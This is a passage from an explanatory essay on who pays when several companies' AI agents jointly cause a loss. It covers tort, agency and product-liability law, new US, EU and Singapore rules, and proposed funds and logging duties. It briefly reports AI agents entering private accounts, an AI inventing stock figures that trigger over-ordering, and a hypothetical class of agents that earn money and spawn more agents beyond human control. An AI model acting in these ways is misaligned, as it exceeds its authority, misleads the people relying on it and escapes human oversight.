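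Product liability makes manufacturers pay for harm from defective products, often without proof of carelessness. It can apply to the developer of B's agent and to the maker of a defective component, such as the agent's language model. US courts have begun to apply it to AI. Moody's *Section 230 immunity for AI chatbot lawsuits 2026* describes a case in which a mother blamed a chatbot for her son's suicide, and the court let her product claim proceed. But product liability mainly covers injuries and damaged property, so it would matter more if the extra parts had brought down a shelf and hurt a warehouse worker.

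American courts generally don't hold the maker of a sound component liable for a defective product built with it unless the maker took a substantial part in the assembly. Anita Srinivasan, in a post for the Berkeley Technology Law Journal, objects that this rule assumes somebody chose fixed components in advance. If an orchestrator picks other companies' agents while it runs, a court has to decide whether the orchestrator's developer "assembled" a product whose parts it never specified.

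In agency law, an agent is a person or company that acts for another. Software can't be an agent in this sense because it is not a legal person, so a court would look at what the firms authorised. If B acted for A, and A had given C good reason to think that B could order 10,000 parts, C could hold A to the purchase. A would then have to recover the money from B because B had exceeded its instructions. D would have a good defence if A had authorised it to pay any invoice that matched an order.

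This reasoning depends on a chain of authorisation, and Anita Srinivasan argues that the chain breaks when agents independently delegate work across companies. A firm may not know which agents acted for it. *Acting with AI* (2026) suggests that courts look for the point where the work departed from what the person had authorised. In the parts case, that point is the misreading by B's agent, but only if A's authorisation was clear enough to show a departure.

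Joint and several liability applies once a court has found several parties liable for the same harm. The claimant can collect the whole sum from any of them, and whoever pays can seek contributions from the rest. The claimant does not have to wait while the firms argue about their shares, but must still show that each firm it sues is liable. The rule is hard on a firm whose agent picks its own partners, because the firm may have to cover the share of a bankrupt company it did not choose to work with.

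### Splitting a $90,000 loss

Suppose a court overcomes these obstacles, finds A blameless, and holds B, C and D equally at fault, so that each owes $30,000. These shares are based on fault and may differ from those given by a formula for causal responsibility.

Now suppose D is insolvent and can pay nothing. Under several liability, each firm owes only its own share, so A cannot collect D's $30,000. Under joint and several liability, A can collect all $90,000 from B, which can then recover $30,000 from C. Some legal systems leave B to bear D's share, while others divide it between B and C.

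| Situation | A's loss | B pays | C pays | D pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three can pay | $0 | $30,000 | $30,000 | $30,000 |
| D insolvent, several liability | $30,000 | $30,000 | $30,000 | $0 |
| D insolvent, joint and several liability, B keeps D's share | $0 | $60,000 | $30,000 | $0 |
| D insolvent, joint and several liability, B and C split D's share | $0 | $45,000 | $45,000 | $0 |

The rule therefore determines who bears the risk that one participant can't pay. If B's agent chose D, it seems fair for B to bear this risk, since B could have told its agent to use only insured firms. The case for making C bear it is weaker, because C may not have known about D until the invoice was sent.

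If the court also found A 10% at fault for its wording and each of the other three 30% at fault, A could recover at most $81,000. With D insolvent, A would receive $81,000 under joint and several liability but only $54,000 under several liability.

### What the new laws settle

Since January 2026, California has barred companies from defending themselves by arguing that an AI system acted on its own. The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025) applies to anyone who "developed, modified, or used" the AI that allegedly caused the harm. According to an analysis for the Legislature, the concern was that defendants can escape liability when harm has an independent cause, and an autonomous system might look like one.

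Under this law, B can't avoid paying A by blaming its agent's autonomy. It can still argue that the harm was unforeseeable, that its agent did not cause it, or that C and D were partly at fault. Anita Srinivasan complains that the law doesn't specify which company loses the autonomy defence when several companies' systems interact. The law's wording seems broad enough to take that defence from all of them, but it leaves open how they should divide the loss.

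The EU's AI Act assigns duties to providers, which develop AI systems or market them under their own name, and to deployers, which use them. For high-risk systems, providers must manage risks and keep technical documentation, and deployers must follow the instructions and arrange human oversight. Under Article 25, which Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers* reproduces, a deployer that puts its own name on a high-risk system takes on the provider's duties.

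The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed most of the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the kind of system. The amendments took effect on 27 July, and Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) calls the postponement their most consequential change. Even when the duties apply, they won't cover ordinary purchasing. The Act also relies on regulators and fines, and doesn't give victims a general right to compensation.

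*Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) sets rules on compensation and replaces the EU's 1985 product liability rules. It applies to products that companies market or put into service after 8 December 2026, while older products stay under the 1985 rules. It counts software as a product but exempts free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity. The change does not help Firm A, because only natural persons can claim, and the directive does not cover damage to property used exclusively for work.

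The injured warehouse worker would be in a better position. If B wrote its agent for its own use, B counts as the manufacturer. The maker of a defective component is also liable if the component was within the manufacturer's control. Anyone liable under the directive can be jointly and severally liable, and can't reduce its payment to the worker because a third party also contributed to the harm. The worker would normally have to prove that the software was defective and caused the injury. But a court must presume one or both if proof is excessively difficult, for example because of technical complexity, and the worker shows that the presumed fact is likely. B could then try to disprove it.

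Under the European Union's definition, a component is within the manufacturer's control if the manufacturer "authorises or consents to" its integration or connection. The definition leaves open whether a company that lets its agent choose partners has consented to each partner the agent chooses. Suppose B's agent finds another company's unit-conversion agent online and uses it. The worker could argue that B consented by giving its agent the power to choose partners, and B could reply that it never agreed to this one. Even if B wins that argument, it may still be liable for its own agent, because courts must consider the foreseeable effects of other products that connect to that agent.

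Singapore has instead issued guidance for companies. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from the infocomm and media regulator IMDA, says that organisations that deploy agents remain accountable for what the agents do. In one example, close to the parts case, an AI system makes up an inventory figure and later steps order far too much stock. The framework advises companies to require human approval for irreversible actions such as payments. It also advises them to settle their obligations to one another by contract, and to reconsider whether they can accept the risk if the contract has gaps.

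This guidance works when companies know their partners before their agents meet. A court might also treat it as evidence of what a careful company does. But guidance alone can't entitle A to compensation from a firm it has no contract with.

### No judgment yet on several firms' AI agents

No court appears to have decided who must pay when several parties' AI agents cause harm together. In June 2026, a German court held Google liable for false answers in its AI search summaries, but that case concerned a single company's system. The court rejected the defence that users could check the answers for themselves, according to *AI and Liability* (Schneier, 2026).

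The American case Amazon v. Perplexity came closer because Perplexity's agents were using Amazon's website. The Indian Express' *Who is liable when AI goes rogue?* reports that an appeals court ruled on 5 August 2026 that Amazon was unlikely to succeed under one anti-hacking law. The agents had entered private customer accounts, but on behalf of human users. The attack on Hugging Face might have produced a judgment about agents that no human had directed, but Hugging Face's chief executive said he had no plans to sue.

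In Quoine v. B2C2 (2020), a fault on a cryptocurrency exchange led automated programs to trade at about 250 times the market rate. The exchange reversed the trades, and Singapore's Court of Appeal held that it had broken its contract by doing so. To decide whether one side had knowingly exploited a mistake, the court considered what the programmer knew when writing the software. This approach made sense because the program always gave the same output for the same input. It is much less helpful for a language model, whose developer may never have thought about the kind of transaction in dispute, such as an order for parts.

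English courts may decide who pays by extending existing law. In July 2026, the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of legal experts, published *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, a legal statement by Lavy, Munden and colleagues. SCL's *UKJT says English law already has the tools to address AI harms* (2026) reports that they concluded England largely doesn't need a special liability regime for AI. The statement doesn't bind courts.

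Two points about developer liability conflict when agents choose their own partners. Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems* describes the view that developers are more likely to be liable the more their systems can do without people. But Legal IT Insider's *AI liability clarified?* notes that developers of general-purpose models will not usually be liable for unforeseeable downstream harms. If a model picks a bad partner, its autonomy makes the developer more likely to be liable on the first point, but the developer could call the choice unforeseeable on the second.

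*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) points out that the taskforce also left open how, in networks, contracts made in advance interact with negligence, agency and vicarious liability (liability for someone else's wrongdoing). For instance, an agreement between B and C that neither will pay for the other's mistakes would not normally stop an injured outsider from suing either of them.

### Making one party pay

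The simplest reform would make whoever deploys an agent liable for the harm it causes. Victims would not have to prove carelessness, and deployers would have a reason to limit what their agents can do. Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn’t Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026) describes a bill, announced by US lawmakers on 1 October, that would expose both the companies that build agents and those that run them to civil and criminal liability when the agents hack something.

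The best objection to deployer liability is that deployers often can't inspect or fix the model. A small firm could have to pay for a defect that only the developer could have found. It could demand that the developer share the cost, but Dickinson Wright notes that a large provider's terms already make business customers "solely responsible" for mistakes by its AI. Deployer liability also doesn't settle which of A, B, C and D should pay, since all four deployed agents.

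Another proposal is to charge whoever was best placed to prevent the harm. Suppose a confirmation message would have cost B 5 cents, reviewing each large order would have cost C $2, and a second look at the invoice would have cost D $5. If all three would have worked equally well, B should pay, because that gives it a reason to add the cheapest safeguard. But it may take a long investigation to establish these costs, and the best-placed party can change with every order if the trading partners change. Firms may therefore not know in advance which of them should take precautions.

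Anita Srinivasan suggests that lawmakers could presume that the developer of the orchestrating agent is primarily responsible, unless the developer proves otherwise. Victims would then know whom to sue first. The presumption would work badly for groups of agents without an appointed orchestrator, such as those on the message board of July 2026.

### Making agents traceable

Anita Srinivasan considers records more important than any one rule for dividing losses. She wants regulators to require a log of every handover between agents that identifies the company that developed each agent. Without such logs, a claimant may be unable to prove which agents contributed to the harm, and a court may have no basis for dividing the loss.

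Existing incentives to keep records are incomplete. Under the European Union's directive, a court must presume that a product was defective if the defendant fails to disclose relevant evidence when required to. But defendants only have to disclose evidence they have, so a company that never recorded its agents' messages may have nothing to disclose. A duty to keep logs would fix this, but it would put privacy and trade secrets at risk.

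Logs also can't settle every dispute about who pays. In the parts case, all four firms could agree on every message and still disagree about whether C had a duty to question the order. An essay in Social Europe argues more broadly that legal liability depends on a causal chain from an actor's conduct to the harm, whereas thousands of interacting agents spread causation across a network. That is a fair worry about very large networks, but in the case of the four firms, a court could identify the misreading and the missed checks, though it would still have to judge them.

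### When nobody can be identified

Researchers at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center borrow from medieval English law on animals. As Harvard Magazine's *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?* explains, Jordi Weinstock, Joshua Joseph and Jonathan Zittrain classify AI systems by how dangerous they are and whether a person or organisation can answer for them:

| | Someone can answer for it | Nobody can answer for it |
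|---|---|---|
| **Low risk** | Pomeranian, such as a city's advice chatbot | Fox, such as an open-source model that thousands of people have copied and changed |
| **High risk** | Pit bull, such as a system that prioritises emergency patients | Wolf, such as agents that earn money and create more agents beyond human control |

Weinstock compares AI agents to dogs and wild animals. Owners would pay for harm by agents that resemble Pomeranians or pit bulls, and the pit bulls would also need closer regulation. Society would mostly tolerate agents that resemble foxes, but regulators should keep those that resemble wolves away from anything dangerous. Weinstock also wants agents to carry digital "dog tags" that identify their owners and permissions.

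The analogy helps decide which agents need strict rules, but it classifies them one at a time. All four purchasing agents count as Pomeranians, so it doesn't help their owners divide $90,000. It also treats losing control of an agent as the same thing as the agent having no owner. The magazine describes the Hugging Face attack as a version of the wolf scenario, but those agents belonged to OpenAI, which can be held responsible for them.

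Weinstock suggests a legal status like a corporation's for autonomous agents that nobody can trace to a person, so that a court could hold the agent itself liable. The main objection is that an agent with no money can't compensate anyone. If the law let owners limit their liability, as shareholders can, a company could assign its riskiest work to an agent with no money. Lawmakers could require each agent to have funds or insurance, but they would need to find somebody to provide them, which is difficult when nobody can trace the agent to a person.

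Legal personality can also take a weaker form. In *Three Liability Regimes for Artificial Intelligence* (2021), the legal scholars Anna Beckers and Gunther Teubner propose that the law treat an autonomous system's wrongful decisions as its own, but require the person or company it acts for to pay for the harm. A could then sue B over a mistake by B's agent without proving that any human at B had been careless. For interconnected systems in which nobody can identify a responsible agent, they propose a fund that the industry pays into.

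*Operational Agency* (2026) describes harm for which such a fund might be the only remedy. An agent on a social network for AI might pick up a harmful strategy from thousands of other agents, so that no single person's choices explain what it did. The European Union's directive already lets member countries set up schemes, preferably without public money, to compensate people injured by defective products when nobody can be held liable or the liable companies are insolvent.

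Keith reports that a panel in Washington discussed a compulsory insurance scheme for catastrophic AI risks, based on the Price-Anderson Act, the US law on nuclear accidents. Under that law, each operator of a large reactor must carry insurance. If an accident costs more than that operator's policy covers, all the operators contribute.

Any common fund can make firms less careful. Suppose 1,000 firms share all losses equally, each has a 1% chance a year of causing a $90,000 loss, and a $300 check would remove that chance. The check would save $900 a year on average, but the firm that paid for it would save only 90 cents, its share of the reduction. Charging careless firms more would restore the incentive, but that requires knowing whose agents caused earlier losses. A fund is therefore easiest to defend if it pays only after a serious attempt to trace the harm has failed, and if it can recover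 the money from anyone later found responsible.
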